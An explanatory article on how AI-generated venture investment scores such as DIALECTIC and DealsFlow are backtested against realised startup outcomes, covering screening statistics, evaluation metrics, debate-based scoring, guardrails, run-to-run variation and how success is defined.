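# Testing AI-generated venture investment scores against realised outcomes

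## Venture screening and the vocabulary of forecast evaluation

Venture capital is money that professional investors put into young private companies in exchange for shares. A venture fund raises money from institutions and wealthy individuals and invests it in dozens of companies. The fund gets money back only if a company is sold to a larger one or lists on a stock exchange, which usually takes years. The first investments come in pre-seed and seed rounds, when a company may have little more than its founders and an early product. If the company does well, a larger round called the Series A normally follows.

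Far more companies ask for money than a fund can examine properly, and some funds have started to use AI systems for the first reading. Some of these systems write arguments for and against an investment and turn them into a number. Researchers check such numbers with a *backtest*, in which they score past companies using only what an investor could have known on the *decision date* (the day the investor had to choose), and then compare the scores with what happened. How much a good result shows depends in large part on how rare success is among startups, which has nothing to do with AI.

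### From a long list to a few investments

Gompers, Gornall and colleagues (2019) give the best account of how funds choose investments in *How do venture capitalists make decisions?*, based on a survey of 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms. The survey ran between November 2015 and March 2016, according to NBER's *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?*. The average firm screened 200 companies a year and invested in four.

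Those averages work out at 50 companies per investment, but the survey's separate stage-by-stage breakdown shows that a firm considers roughly 100 companies for each deal it closes. It meets the management of about one in four, and a third of those reach a partners' meeting. About half of the companies discussed there go on to due diligence, the formal investigation in which the firm calls references and studies the market. Roughly a third of those receive a term sheet, which sets out the investor's conditions. Firms issue 1.7 term sheets per closed deal because rivals bid for the same companies and some deals collapse over the legal documents.

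Venture firms put almost all their effort into the companies that pass early screening. An average deal takes 83 days to close, with 118 hours of due diligence and ten reference calls, while three quarters of companies drop out before anyone at the firm meets their management. If a fund rejects a company that later succeeds, it probably does so early and with little evidence.

The ratio varies by field (151 companies per investment for information technology firms, 78 for healthcare firms), but one in a hundred is a fair rule of thumb. *Longtime investor Martin Tobias says no to 99% of startups* (Schlosser, 2026) gives the same proportion for one investor today. The lists can be much longer than 200. *DIALECTIC* (Bae, Malberg and colleagues, 2026) began with the watchlists of five funds, which added 3,441 companies in 2021, close to 700 per fund.

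Of the venture capitalists who answered the survey, 44% said they often make gut decisions, and only 11% said they analyse their past investments quantitatively. So most funds probably have no measured record of their own to compare with AI-generated scores.

### Most investments lose money and a few pay for the rest

Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, studied every US startup in a commercial database that received its first early-stage venture round between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended at a loss to their investors. Only 6% returned more than five times the money invested, and those startups produced about half of the group's gross return. The database lacked exit values for many acquisitions and failures, so Kerr and his co-authors had to estimate them, but the pattern held under a wide range of assumptions.

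European results look similar but somewhat worse. *The European venture capital landscape* (Prencipe, 2017) covers 2,065 completed investments by funds backed by the European Investment Fund, a public body. Investors had written off about 70% of these investments or sold them below cost. The 4% that returned more than five times their cost produced almost half of all proceeds. Weighted by the amount invested, the average investment returned 1.16 times its cost and the median 0.12 times. On average, a single exit above five times cost returned 44% of the fund that had made the investment.

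The most recent figures come from the data company PitchBook. *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (Stanford, 2025) reports that about 80% of investments returned between zero and one times their cost and fewer than 5% returned twenty times or more. The three loss figures (55%, 70% and 80%) aren't strictly comparable because they cover different markets and periods, and Stanford's lowest band may include investments that broke even. All three sources nonetheless show a similar distribution, in which most investments make no profit and a few return many times their cost.

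A single fund's portfolio can show the same pattern. Tang and Carson (2026), in *DealsFlow*, obtained the records of 243 investments by a British manager of early-stage funds. The manager had already written off 47 of them, many of the rest were still too young to judge, and ten companies accounted for 50.6% of the portfolio's total value.

When few investments produce large returns, it is hard to tell luck from skill. If a fund has 20 investments, each with an independent 6% chance of returning more than five times its cost, it should expect about one such winner. But it has a 29% chance (0.94^20) of getting none, even if it chose well.

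Kerr and colleagues compared the scores that partners at one large, successful venture firm gave companies at the time of the first investment with the companies' eventual return multiples. The correlation was 0.1, which is close to zero. But every company in the sample had already passed the firm's own selection, and scores nearly always predict less within a group of finalists than they would across all applicants. The low correlation therefore doesn't mean that the partners were guessing when they turned down the other 99% of applicants. It does mean that there is room for a better ranking, though nobody should expect a very good one.

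### Why funds want a machine to rank applications

Tang and Carson write that early-stage funds in Britain get far more unsolicited applications than their analysts can read closely. They timed a manual first check on 20 applications, which meant reading the pitch deck, looking up the company register, searching for founders and competitors, and writing a summary. The check took 44.7 minutes on average. At that pace, 1,000 applications would take one analyst about 745 hours, or nearly 19 forty-hour weeks. AI has also made applications easier to produce. *VCs backed the AI boom. Now founders are burying them in slop* (Robbins, 2026) describes founders' use of AI in emails and pitch decks as the newest screening test for investors.

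Bae and colleagues describe venture screening as a trade-off between how carefully a fund examines each company and how many companies it examines. A good ranking eases this trade-off because analysts can concentrate on the highest-ranked companies.

Two systems and two datasets recur in this research. DIALECTIC, from Bae and colleagues, uses a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) to write, criticise and refine arguments for and against a startup, then scores the company by comparing the two sides. DealsFlow, from Tang and Carson, uses a language model to rate a pitch deck in six categories. Ordinary code then combines the ratings and can lower but not raise them. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 9,000 anonymised founder profiles, each labelled to show whether the founder's company became a very large success. *PHBench* (Ihlamur, Griffin and Chen,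 2026) links 67,292 featured launches on Product Hunt, a website where people present and vote on new products, to the Series A rounds that some of the companies raised within 18 months.

### One example for the main terms

In a hypothetical example, a fund has received applications from 1,000 companies, 20 of which became successes. *Success* means whatever outcome the evaluators chose to count, which varies between tests. A system gives each company a *decision score*, a number used to rank it, and picks the companies that score above a chosen *threshold*. At one threshold, the system picks 50 companies, 5 of which are successes.

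| | Succeeded | Did not succeed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Not picked | 15 | 935 | 950 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Suppose a system picks 50 out of 1,000 companies, and 20 of the 1,000 succeed, including 5 of the 50 picked. The *base rate* is the share of all companies that succeed (20 out of 1,000, or 2%). *Precision* is the share of picked companies that succeed (5 out of 50, or 10%). *Recall* is the share of all successes that the system picked (5 out of 20, or 25%). *Lift* is precision divided by the base rate (10% over 2%, or 5). A lift of 5 means the system found five times as many successes as picking 50 companies at random would find on average.

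Whether that is a good result depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If a lower threshold let 200 companies pass and 10 of them succeeded, recall would double to 50%, but precision would halve to 5% and lift would fall to 2.5. Ihlamur and colleagues prefer precision, arguing that bad picks take up scarce analyst time, while a fund can still find a missed company through other channels. Bae and colleagues prefer recall in early screening, where they consider missing a strong company worse than looking at a weak one.

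Whether precision or recall matters more seems to depend on what happens to a company after the system picks it. If each pick gets only the 44.7-minute check, 50 picks take about 37 hours, and a fund can tolerate many bad ones. If each pick went through the survey's average of 118 hours of due diligence, the same 50 would take 5,900 hours. Precision and recall also count every success equally, although investors' returns differ greatly from one success to another. This skew strengthens the case for recall, because one of the 15 missed successes may be the company that would have paid for the whole fund.

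Precision also depends on the base rate. The system in the table picks 25% of successes and 4.6% of failures (45 out of 980). If it kept those rates on 1,000 companies of which 90 succeed, it would pick about 22 successes and 42 failures, and its precision would rise from 10% to 35%. This matters because 9% of the companies in VCBench are successes, while Chen and colleagues put the real-world rate at 1.9%.

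Lift corrects for some of this, but its maximum depends on the base rate. Precision can't exceed 100%, so lift can't exceed one divided by the base rate. The highest possible lift is 4 in DIALECTIC's test data, where 25% of the companies succeeded, about 11 in VCBench, and about 127 in PHBench, where the base rate is 0.78%. A lift of 5 would therefore be modest in PHBench but impossible in DIALECTIC's data.

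### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy is the share of all cases that a system gets right. The system in the table correctly picked 5 successes and passed over 935 failures, so its accuracy is 94%. A system that rejected every company would have a higher accuracy, 98%, because it would be right about all 980 failures, but it would never find anything to invest in.

A system that rejects every company can be more accurate than a useful one because nearly all the companies fail. Compared with rejecting everyone, each correct pick adds one right answer and each wrong pick removes one, so picking companies raises accuracy only if more than half of the picks succeed. Hardly any investor manages that when successes are this rare. On PHBench, rejecting everything would be 99.2% accurate, so Ihlamur and colleagues judge models on measures that give weight to precision.

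### Ranking well and giving the right probabilities

So far the example has used a single threshold. *Discrimination* is how well the scores rank successes above failures across the whole list, regardless of the size of the scores. One common measure of it is the AUC, the share of all possible pairs of one success and one failure (20 times 980, or 19,600 pairs in the example) in which the success has the higher score. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5 on average.

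*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and what happens. Of all the companies to which a calibrated system gives 5%, about 5% succeed.

A system can separate stronger companies from weaker ones without being well calibrated, and vice versa. Suppose it gives each of the 50 picked companies a 60% chance of success and each of the other 950 a 30% chance. It ranks the two groups correctly, since 10% of the picked companies succeed compared with 1.6% of the rest. But the probabilities are far too high, because they imply 315 successes and there were only 20. Suppose a second system gives all 1,000 companies a 2% chance. It is perfectly calibrated, because 2% of them succeed, but its scores don't help an analyst decide which application to open first. A third system that gave 10% to the first group and 1.6% to the second would have both properties.

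Discrimination is enough for deciding what to read first. Neither DIALECTIC's decision score nor DealsFlow's score out of 100 is a probability, so a DealsFlow score of 70 doesn't mean a 70% chance of any outcome. This becomes a problem when a fund uses such a score to decide whether an investment is worth its price.

If a success returns 20 times the money and a failure returns nothing, an investment breaks even at a 5% chance of success. A fund that believed the first system's forecasts of 60% and 30% would expect to make money on every company on the list. But if it invested the same amount in all 1,000, it would get back 40% of its money. A fund that believed the flat 2% forecast would invest in nothing, although the 50 picked companies would have doubled its money.

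## Turning arguments for and against an investment into a score

DIALECTIC calculates its decision score by rating the quality of each argument for and against an investment, then subtracting one side's total from the other's. The score isn't a probability, because the system never estimates one. Bae and colleagues, who presented DIALECTIC at a computational linguistics conference in March 2026, describe a debate between several agents. The agents are all GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, working under different instructions.

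### From four questions to a set of arguments

Bae and colleagues start with four questions about each company: whether its sector, stage and location suit the fund; who the founders are and what they have done; what the product does and what protects it from imitation; and how large the market is and what need the company meets. The model breaks each question into a tree of narrower ones that suit the company's industry. In an example from the prompt, a question about market size leads to one about total demand, which leads to questions about the number of potential customers and the industry's total revenue.

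The model then answers the questions in the tree from the bottom up. For the lowest-level questions, it has a summary of the company and can search the web, filtered to results from before the company announced its first funding round. For higher-level questions, it can't search and has to combine the answers below them. All later steps rely on the resulting list of questions and short answers for their facts.

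Next the model writes five arguments for investing and five against, each citing entries in the fact base. In each round of revision, it writes a rebuttal of three or four sentences to each argument, then rates the argument, with the rebuttal beside it, on 14 criteria. It then rewrites the argument to improve its ratings, and the system keeps the highest-rated arguments on each side. Bae and colleagues call this process "survival of the fittest". The version they chose runs two rounds and keeps four arguments a side, so only one argument in five is dropped, and any benefit probably comes more from the rewriting than from the selection.

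The 14 criteria come from an academic taxonomy of argument quality. Eight concern the reasoning, such as whether the premises are believable and whether the argument deals with the main counterarguments. The other six concern presentation and persuasive force: the author's credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, suitable style, arrangement, and success in persuading investors. The model rates each argument from 1 to 7 on every criterion and the system adds the ratings, so an argument's quality score lies between 14 and 98.

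### The decision score, with an example

The formula is short:

decision score = total quality of the arguments for − total quality of the arguments against + τ

The last term, τ, is a number that the fund chooses. The system picks a company if the decision score is above zero. Suppose the surviving arguments about a hypothetical company have these quality scores:

| Argument | For investing | Against investing |
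|---|---|---|
| Best | 82 | 80 |
| Second | 79 | 76 |
| Third | 77 | 73 |
| Fourth | 74 | 71 |
| Total | 312 | 300 |

With τ at zero, the decision score is 12 and the system picks the company. A fund that wants a margin of safety might set τ to −20, which lowers the score to −8, so the system rejects the company. Since τ is the same for every company, changing it can affect how many companies the system picks but not how they rank.

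A difference of 12 is small. With four arguments a side, the score (leaving out τ) combines 112 ratings and can range from −336 to 336. In the example, the average rating is 5.57 for the arguments in favour and 5.36 for those against, a difference of about 0.2 on a seven-point scale.

### What the number measures

The decision score measures how much more convincing a language model judges the case for investing to be than the case against. None of the 14 criteria measures how likely the company is to succeed, and they assess factual accuracy only indirectly. The first criterion is whether the premises are plausible given the collected facts, but the evaluator's prompt contains only the argument and the rebuttal, not those facts. A misstated fact may therefore go undetected unless the rebuttal points it out.

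The score also depends little on how much an argument matters. Suppose one argument is that the founders don't own their key patent, and another is that the market is crowded. The patent problem might end the deal on its own, but if both arguments are well made, they may both score about 80. The score reflects importance mainly through the criterion for whether an argument helps to settle the overall investment question, which is worth at most 7 points out of 98.

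Bae and colleagues found that the arguments cite each kind of fact almost exactly in proportion to its share of the fact base. Market facts made up 15.5% of the fact base and 15.3% of the citations, and team facts made up 20.2% and 20.5%. So the shape of the question trees largely determines how much each topic features in the arguments, and no one at the fund decides how much the team or the market should count.

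The instructions for the two sides also differ. An argument for investing can be up to 100 words long, while an argument against is two or three sentences. If longer arguments earn higher ratings, every company's score rises by a similar amount, and τ can correct for that. But Bae and colleagues also tell the model that missing data isn't a good argument against a company. An investor might be wary of a company that gives no sign of having customers, and this rule makes it hard for the score to reflect that.

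The method could still work if strong companies supply better material for the case in favour, because the quality of the arguments would then carry some information about the outcome. But a language model can write a fairly persuasive case for almost any company, so only a backtest can show whether that information is enough.

### More refinement, higher ratings, worse ranking

Bae and colleagues tried different numbers of refinement rounds on 129 companies and measured the results by average precision, which summarises precision over all possible thresholds. About 32 of the companies were successes, meaning they had raised a Series A or later round by September 2025, so a random ranking would score about 0.25, the base rate.

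Average precision rose over the first two rounds of refinement and fell from the third round on, while the quality ratings kept rising. After the second round, the model was therefore giving higher ratings to arguments that predicted outcomes less well. Bae and colleagues suspect over-refinement, in which rewriting makes the arguments repetitive or moves them away from the evidence. This seems plausible, since the instruction at that step is to reach better quality scores, and either better wording or better evidence can raise them.

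This is the most direct evidence that the ratings measure something other than the chance of success, but it isn't strong. With about 32 successes, average precision can change noticeably when a few companies swap places in the ranking, so both the peak at two rounds and the later fall may be partly due to chance. On the companies that Bae and colleagues held back for the final test, the chosen version scored 0.24, about what a random ranking would get.

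### DealsFlow: ratings that code can only lower

DealsFlow doesn't use competing arguments. The model reads the pitch deck, an extract from the company register and the results of up to ten web searches, then rates the company from 0 to 100 in six categories. Code then takes a weighted average of the ratings. The weights are 2 for founders, 1.5 each for market, financials, traction (signs of real demand, such as revenue) and differentiation, and 1 for vision. Tang and Carson agreed these weights with the fund's investment committee and didn't tune them on the companies in the backtest.

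Two guardrails can then lower the result. The first applies to the four categories that outside evidence could confirm, which are all except founders and vision. If the model marks one of these as supported only by the pitch deck, or by nothing, code caps its rating at 78 for an early-stage company, 70 if the stage is unknown and 60 for a later-stage one. The second guardrail is the *sceptic*, a second call to the same model that reviews the ratings and evidence and proposes changes. Code accepts only reductions, of at most 20 points per category.

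Suppose a seed-stage company gets 80 for vision, 85 for market, 70 for financials, 82 for founders, 88 for traction and 75 for differentiation. The weighted average is 80.1. If only the market claims lack outside support, the ceiling lowers the market rating to 78 and the average to 78.9. The sceptic then proposes 60 for traction and 90 for founders. The code limits the traction cut to 20 points, which gives 68, and ignores the proposed increase for founders. The final score is 75.6.

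Tang and Carson tested the guardrails by switching them off. They compared each version's scores with the return multiples (total value divided by the amount invested) of 142 investments that were at least three years old. They measured the match by rank correlation, which is 1 if the scores put the investments in the same order as their returns and about 0 if the scores are unrelated to returns.

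| Version | Rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrails | 0.381 | 0.239 to 0.512 |
| Ceiling only | 0.384 | 0.238 to 0.517 |
| Sceptic only | 0.435 | 0.301 to 0.555 |
| Both | 0.451 | 0.317 to 0.570 |

A simple statistical model that used only sector, stage and the size of the fund's first cheque reached 0.27 (0.11 to 0.43).

Most of the uncertainty in the table's intervals comes from which companies happened to be in the portfolio. This affects every version alike, so the versions can differ in quality even though their intervals overlap heavily. Tang and Carson therefore also compared the versions on the same companies. The two guardrails together raised the correlation by 0.070 (interval 0.035 to 0.105), so some improvement is likely. Adding the ceiling to the sceptic raised it by only 0.016, and the interval (−0.006 to 0.040) includes zero.

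Lowering every score by the same amount wouldn't change the ranking, so the sceptic could help only by lowering the scores of weak companies more than those of strong ones. Used alone, the sceptic lowered the mean score of investments that the fund later wrote off from 67.5 to 63.3, but the mean score of investments worth more than twice their cost fell only from 79.8 to 78.6.

### Why the lower-only rule may not deserve the credit

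The version with the sceptic adds a second call to the model and doesn't let that call raise a score. Tang and Carson didn't test these two changes separately, so a reviewer that could move scores in either direction might have done just as well. They also point out that combining any two calls would reduce random error in the ratings, even if the second call wasn't sceptical.

A rough calculation suggests that less random error is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Nobody has measured how strongly two independent runs of the basic version correlate with each other, but if that correlation were 0.9, averaging the runs would raise the correlation with returns from 0.381 to only about 0.39. To reach 0.435, the correlation between runs would have to be as low as 0.53, and scores that inconsistent would be a serious problem in themselves.

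Hindsight is another possible explanation. DealsFlow's searches had no date limit, and the register extract showed each company's current status. A sceptic looking for contradictions could therefore have lowered a failed company's rating because the evidence already showed the failure. To credit the lower-only rule, one would need a test that used only evidence from before the decision date and included a comparison with a reviewer that could raise or lower ratings and made the same number of calls.

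### Evidence on arguing both sides

*Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) tested whether listing reasons for and against an answer helps people judge how likely they are to be right. Volunteers answered general-knowledge questions with two possible answers and said how sure they were of each choice. People are usually overconfident on such questions, and only about 75% of the answers they are 90% sure of are right. When volunteers in the first experiment wrote down every reason they could find for and against both answers before choosing, their calibration improved markedly.

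The second experiment, with 200 people, required fewer reasons. Writing one reason against the chosen answer improved calibration, while writing one reason for it had no effect. Writing one of each improved calibration slightly, but the change wasn't statistically significant. Koriat and colleagues noticed that people who had to give both often wrote a counterargument that only qualified the supporting reason.

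People also made little use of the counterarguments they did write. In the first experiment, confidence correlated at 0.56 with the total strength of the reasons for the chosen answer and at zero with the strength of the reasons against it. DIALECTIC avoids this neglect because it writes the two sides separately and gives them equal weight in the subtraction. DealsFlow's sceptic is closer to asking people for a single reason against their answer, which did work.

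However, better calibration doesn't necessarily mean better ranking. *Categorical Confidence*, another study of overconfidence, suggests that asking people for contradicting reasons may simply hint that they should lower their probabilities. That would improve overconfident people's calibration even if they got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Similarly, the *Startup Success Forecasting Framework (SSFF)* reports that language models predict success far too often when asked directly. A list of objections might bring those forecasts down to a sensible level without improving the ranking of the companies.

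### Debate between language models

Experiments with language models give little reason to expect argument alone to improve forecasts much. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 variations on a plain forecasting prompt, using 100 questions about future events and four models from 2024. Accuracy was measured with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. The models averaged between 0.208 and 0.227.

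Asking for pros and cons lowered the Brier score by 0.009 and asking for a simulated debate lowered it by 0.003, but neither change was statistically significant. In a simpler analysis, asking for pros and cons looked helpful, but not after correcting for the number of prompts tested. The "Propose-Evaluate-Select" prompt, which, judging by its name, is closest to DIALECTIC's procedure, raised the Brier score by 0.033, the worst result of any prompt. Schoenegger and colleagues then combined the prompts that had looked promising, including pros and cons, and added two reasoning models, but no combination reliably beat the plain prompt.

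Newer models have forecast slightly better after reading each other's reasoning, but only in groups of different models. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) put 202 questions to groups of three models. Each model forecast alone, read the others' reasoning and then forecast again. They scored the forecasts by log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily and is better when lower.

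| Group | Information | Change in log loss | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Same for all | −0.020 | 0.017 |
| Three different models | Different for each | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Three copies of one model | Same for all | +0.020 | 0.14 |
| Three copies of one model | Different for each | +0.008 | 0.72 |

Only one of the four results is statistically significant. Schneider and Schramm didn't correct for running four tests, and the simplest correction (multiplying the p-value by four) would put its p-value above the usual 0.05 limit too. Even taken at face value, the improvement is only about 4%.

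The evidence each participant sees may matter more than whether they debate. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave three copies of one model a shared half of the evidence on each question and split the other half between them. The copies then exchanged reasons and forecast again. On 375 questions from a prediction market, this method had a Brier score 12–18% better than the strongest alternatives. Most of the gain from discussion disappeared when every copy saw the same evidence. Li and colleagues explain that copies with the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes, which discussion can't cancel out.

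Schneider and Schramm found no extra benefit from giving each model different information. But the information they supplied didn't significantly improve the forecasts of models working alone, so there was probably little to gain from sharing it. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) reviews the wider research and finds that debate doesn't reliably beat asking several times and combining the answers, and that models sometimes abandon a correct answer after reading another model's flawed reasoning.

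Both DIALECTIC and DealsFlow use one model and one body of evidence, the set-up that helped least in these experiments. None of the experiments tested DIALECTIC's exact method, which uses fixed opposing roles, rated arguments and a final ranking. In the closest comparison, Bae and colleagues also gave GPT-5 mini the same facts about each company and asked only for a yes-or-no investment decision. Its precision was about the same as DIALECTIC's.

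A fund therefore shouldn't assume that the debate improves the ranking. It may still want the arguments, because an analyst can read and check them and a yes-or-no answer can't sort a long list. Letting the sceptic use sources that the first call hasn't seen may do more to improve the score, though neither team has tried this.

### Variation between runs

A language model's output is partly random, and a setting called temperature controls how much it varies. Bae and colleagues set it to 0.5 for every step except answering questions, where they set it to 0. Tang and Carson set it to 0.1 throughout, and they cite earlier findings that the output of commercially hosted models can vary even at 0. Searches add more variation. DealsFlow uses fixed search queries but rotates between search engines and stores results for only 24 hours. In DIALECTIC, the model's output determines when to search,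 so a second run may start from different facts.

How much the scores vary as a result is unknown. Tang and Carson scored each company once per version and acknowledge that they didn't measure variation between runs. Bae and colleagues don't report repeated runs either.

Even modest variation between runs could change the decision for companies near the threshold. Suppose the quality scores of the eight arguments in the earlier example vary independently between runs, each with a standard deviation of 4 points. The decision score would then have a standard deviation of about 11 points (4 × √8). A company whose score averaged 12 would fall below zero, and so change from a pick to a pass, in about one run in seven. Averaging five runs would cut the standard deviation to about 5 points and the chance of a wrong pass to under 1%.

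DealsFlow's scores are also close together outside the top group. The median was 65.2 for investments the fund wrote off, 65.0 for others that had lost value and 70.9 for those still valued at cost. A six-point change between runs would be enough to move a company from the median for write-offs to the median for investments still valued at cost.

A fund can measure this fairly easily by scoring each company several times on the same stored facts, which isolates the model's randomness, and then several times with new searches. The first set of runs would also show whether averaging could explain the sceptic's gain.

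### Whether the stated reasons produced the score

DIALECTIC's score is the sum of the ratings given to its surviving arguments, each of which lists the facts it draws on. An analyst can therefore see which arguments produced the score, but not why the model rated them as it did. The model may have rated an argument highly for its evidence, for its fluent prose, or because it recognised the company, whose name is part of the data. The evaluator also writes a short justification for each rating, but this comes from the same model and may not be the real reason.

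When the model revises an argument in favour, it is told that it is sure the company is a good investment, and when it revises one against, that it is sure of the opposite. Readers should therefore treat the arguments as advocacy, not as a neutral account of what the system found.

Tang and Carson cite earlier research in which a model's stated reasoning didn't reflect what had led to its answer, so they store the list of sources and the ratings before and after each guardrail. An analyst can then see how many points the ceiling or the sceptic took off, but not why the first call gave the founders 82 rather than 70. Two reviewers checked 240 claims in 20 DealsFlow reports and found that the cited source fully supported 202 of them. This makes the reports more useful to an analyst, but a claim can be true and well sourced without having affected the rating.

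A better check would be to change the facts. If a leading argument for a company is that its founder sold an earlier business, the fund can delete that sale from the fact base and run the system again. The score should fall by more than it normally varies between runs. If it doesn't, the sale probably didn't produce the score. Neither team reports such a test.

### Rules instead of free argument

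Some researchers avoid both problems by having the model write rules and leaving the scoring to ordinary code. In *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning*, Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues (2026) showed a model 120 founder profiles and asked it to write rules as short Python programs. One rule checks whether a founder attended a top-50 university and has already sold a company or taken one public. Code applies the rules to all 4,500 founders in the public part of VCBench, drops the rules that don't predict success and uses a standard statistical model to combine the rest. The same founder gets the same score every time, and anyone can see which rules produced it.

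Of the founders predicted to succeed, 37.5% did, compared with 9% of all founders. Success meant a sale, listing or fundraising above $500 million. The 37.5% figure is probably somewhat too high, because Mahesh and colleagues chose the rules using all the founders, including those they then tested the rules on.

Rules can also keep the arguments for and against an investment separate. *LLM-AR* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model writes if-then rules for success and for failure, each with a probability attached. A logic engine uses these rules to compute a founder's probabilities of success and failure separately, and picks the founder only if the first is high enough and the second low enough. On 6,000 founders, 10% of whom met a similar definition of success, precision was 59.5% and recall was 8.7%. When a small language model applied the same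 rules in place of the engine, precision fell to 46.2% and recall rose to 12.0%.

These systems need data in fixed fields, such as degrees, job titles and earlier exits. They can't evaluate pitch-deck claims that nobody has turned into fields, and such claims may be most of the evidence about a very young company.

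## Deciding what counts as success and when to count it

The result of a backtest depends heavily on how its evaluators define success, and researchers haven't settled on a definition. *Deconstructing the Crystal Ball* (Jafari, Mobini Dehkordi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 57 studies that used AI to predict how startups would do. In 19 of them, success meant an exit (a sale or a stock market listing) or a company's operating status. In 13 it meant a funding round, and in six it meant survival or long-term viability. Only four studies used a valuation or a return to investors.

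The definitions in the main datasets produce base rates from under 1% to 70%.

| Dataset | What counts as success | When it counts | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIALECTIC | Series A or later round | By 1 September 2025 | 25% |
| PHBench | Series A | Within 18 months of a Product Hunt launch | 0.78% |
| VCBench | Sale or listing above $500 million, or more than $500 million raised | Within about eight years of founding | 1.9% in the market, 9% in the dataset |
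| DealsFlow | Investment worth more than twice its cost | In July 2026, at least three years after investment | 15% |
| DealsFlow | Investment not written off | In July 2026, at least three years after investment | 70% |

The two DealsFlow rows describe the same 142 investments, but a precision of 30% would be about twice the base rate under one definition of success and less than half the base rate under the other.

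### A funding round is other investors' opinion

A Series A shows that other investors thought a company was worth backing at that price, but not that the company will make money for anyone. Jafari and colleagues point out that a startup can raise a Series A and still fail, or stay private and do very well. A company that grows on its own revenue and never needs a Series A counts as a failure in both DIALECTIC's data and PHBench.

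A Series A also comes early in a company's life. In *Seed Series A and B Startups Fail at Similar Rates*, Walker (2026) used data from Carta, which makes software for tracking who owns a startup's shares, and found that startups at the seed, Series A and Series B stages reached the next stage within two years at similar rates. Raising a Series A therefore doesn't seem to make a startup much more likely to reach the next stage.

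A further problem with DIALECTIC is that the model rates arguments partly on how well they would persuade venture investors, and the label shows whether venture investors were persuaded. If investors and the model both overrated a sector, the model's scores would look accurate even if the companies later collapsed. This may not matter to a fund that wants to know which startups will raise more money, but the fund can't conclude from such a test that the scores would improve its returns.

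A system that predicts funding rounds well may predict exits poorly, because different facts predict each. *What Matters Most?* (2025), which combined the results of earlier prediction studies, found that funding history and market sector mattered most for predicting a funding round. For exits, longer-term signs of viability and the quality of a company's group of investors mattered more.

VCBench's label is closer to what investors want, since a sale above $500 million usually makes early investors a lot of money. Chen and colleagues class a company as unsuccessful if it raised between $100,000 and $4 million at the start and had no exit, listing or substantial further funding within eight years. Read literally, these definitions leave out a company that sold for $100 million, although it could have been an excellent seed investment. This probably makes the test easier than real screening,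 because only clear successes and clear failures remain.

### A yes-or-no label ignores the size of the return

PHBench counts each success equally, regardless of how much the company raised. The median Series A in PHBench was $15 million, but the software company Lovable raised $200 million in its Series A, 237 days after its launch.

Suppose two systems each pick ten companies, a fund invests the same amount in all of them, and failures return nothing. Four of the first system's picks succeed, and each returns 2.1 times its cost. Only one of the second system's picks succeeds, but it returns 14.7 times its cost, as the best investment in the DealsFlow portfolio did. The first system's picks lose 16% of the money invested in them despite a precision of 40%, while the second system's picks make a 47% profit with a precision of only 10%.

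Return multiples keep information that a yes-or-no label discards. *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (2026) measures venture investors by the average multiple of the startups in their portfolios. Tang and Carson also use multiples, but their main measure, rank correlation, depends only on the order of the returns. If the best investment had returned 100 times its cost instead of 14.7, the correlation would be the same.

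The multiples in the DealsFlow data also rest largely on opinion. The portfolio's total value was £417.2 million, but investors had received only £46.4 million of that. The other 89% was the manager's own valuation of unsold shares. The manager invested only 48.5% of the capital in first rounds and later put more into companies that were doing well, presumably at higher prices. The multiple on all the money invested therefore probably understates how well the first decision turned out, which is what a screening score should predict.

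### Young investments haven't had time to fail

Outcomes take years to arrive, so they may still be incomplete when evaluators record them, a problem called *censoring*. Evaluators may label a company a failure before it has had time to succeed, or see an investment as safe because it has not failed yet. Tang and Carson recorded the DealsFlow outcomes as they stood on 8 July 2026.

| Years since investment | Investments | Written off | Still valued at cost | Worth more than twice cost |
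|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 | 73 | 0 (0%) | 59 (81%) | 4 (5%) |
| 2 to 3 | 28 | 4 (14%) | 17 (61%) | 0 (0%) |
| 3 to 5 | 93 | 28 (30%) | 24 (26%) | 7 (8%) |
| 5 or more | 49 | 15 (31%) | 2 (4%) | 15 (31%) |

The manager had written off 30% of the investments aged three to five years, but none of the 73 under two years old. Most of the younger investments were still on the books at cost, typically because the manager hadn't revalued them yet, so the difference doesn't mean that the manager had become better at choosing companies.

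In data like these, a score can appear to predict outcomes when it only tracks the age of each investment. Tang and Carson fitted a simple statistical model that used only the year of each investment. Its AUC for telling write-offs from other investments was 0.72, about the same as the 0.71 for DealsFlow's full score on the older investments. A language model's score could unintentionally reflect a company's age, for instance through dates in the pitch deck.

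To remove this effect, Tang and Carson limited their main test to the 142 investments that were at least three years old. Among these, the entry year had an AUC of 0.45 (95% interval 0.34 to 0.55), no better than chance. They lost little evidence about failures, since the 101 investments they dropped included only four of the 47 write-offs.

Three years seems long enough for write-offs to appear but too short for large gains. The write-off rate was about the same for investments aged three to five years (30%) and for older ones (31%). But the share worth more than twice their cost was 8% in the younger group and 31% in the older. Some of that gap may come from market conditions when the manager invested. Still, among the 142 older investments, entry year alone had an AUC of 0.64 (0.50 to 0.77) for identifying those worth more than twice their cost. A fund that defines success as a large return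 should therefore set a higher minimum age than one that only wants to predict write-offs.

### Giving every company the same amount of time

Companies that meet a minimum age can still have follow-up periods of different lengths. The companies in DIALECTIC's data raised their first rounds between January 2021 and February 2023, and Bae and colleagues used funding records from 1 September 2025 for all of them. The earliest companies therefore had four years and eight months to raise a Series A, while the latest had two and a half years. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a similar bias in VCBench against companies founded later.

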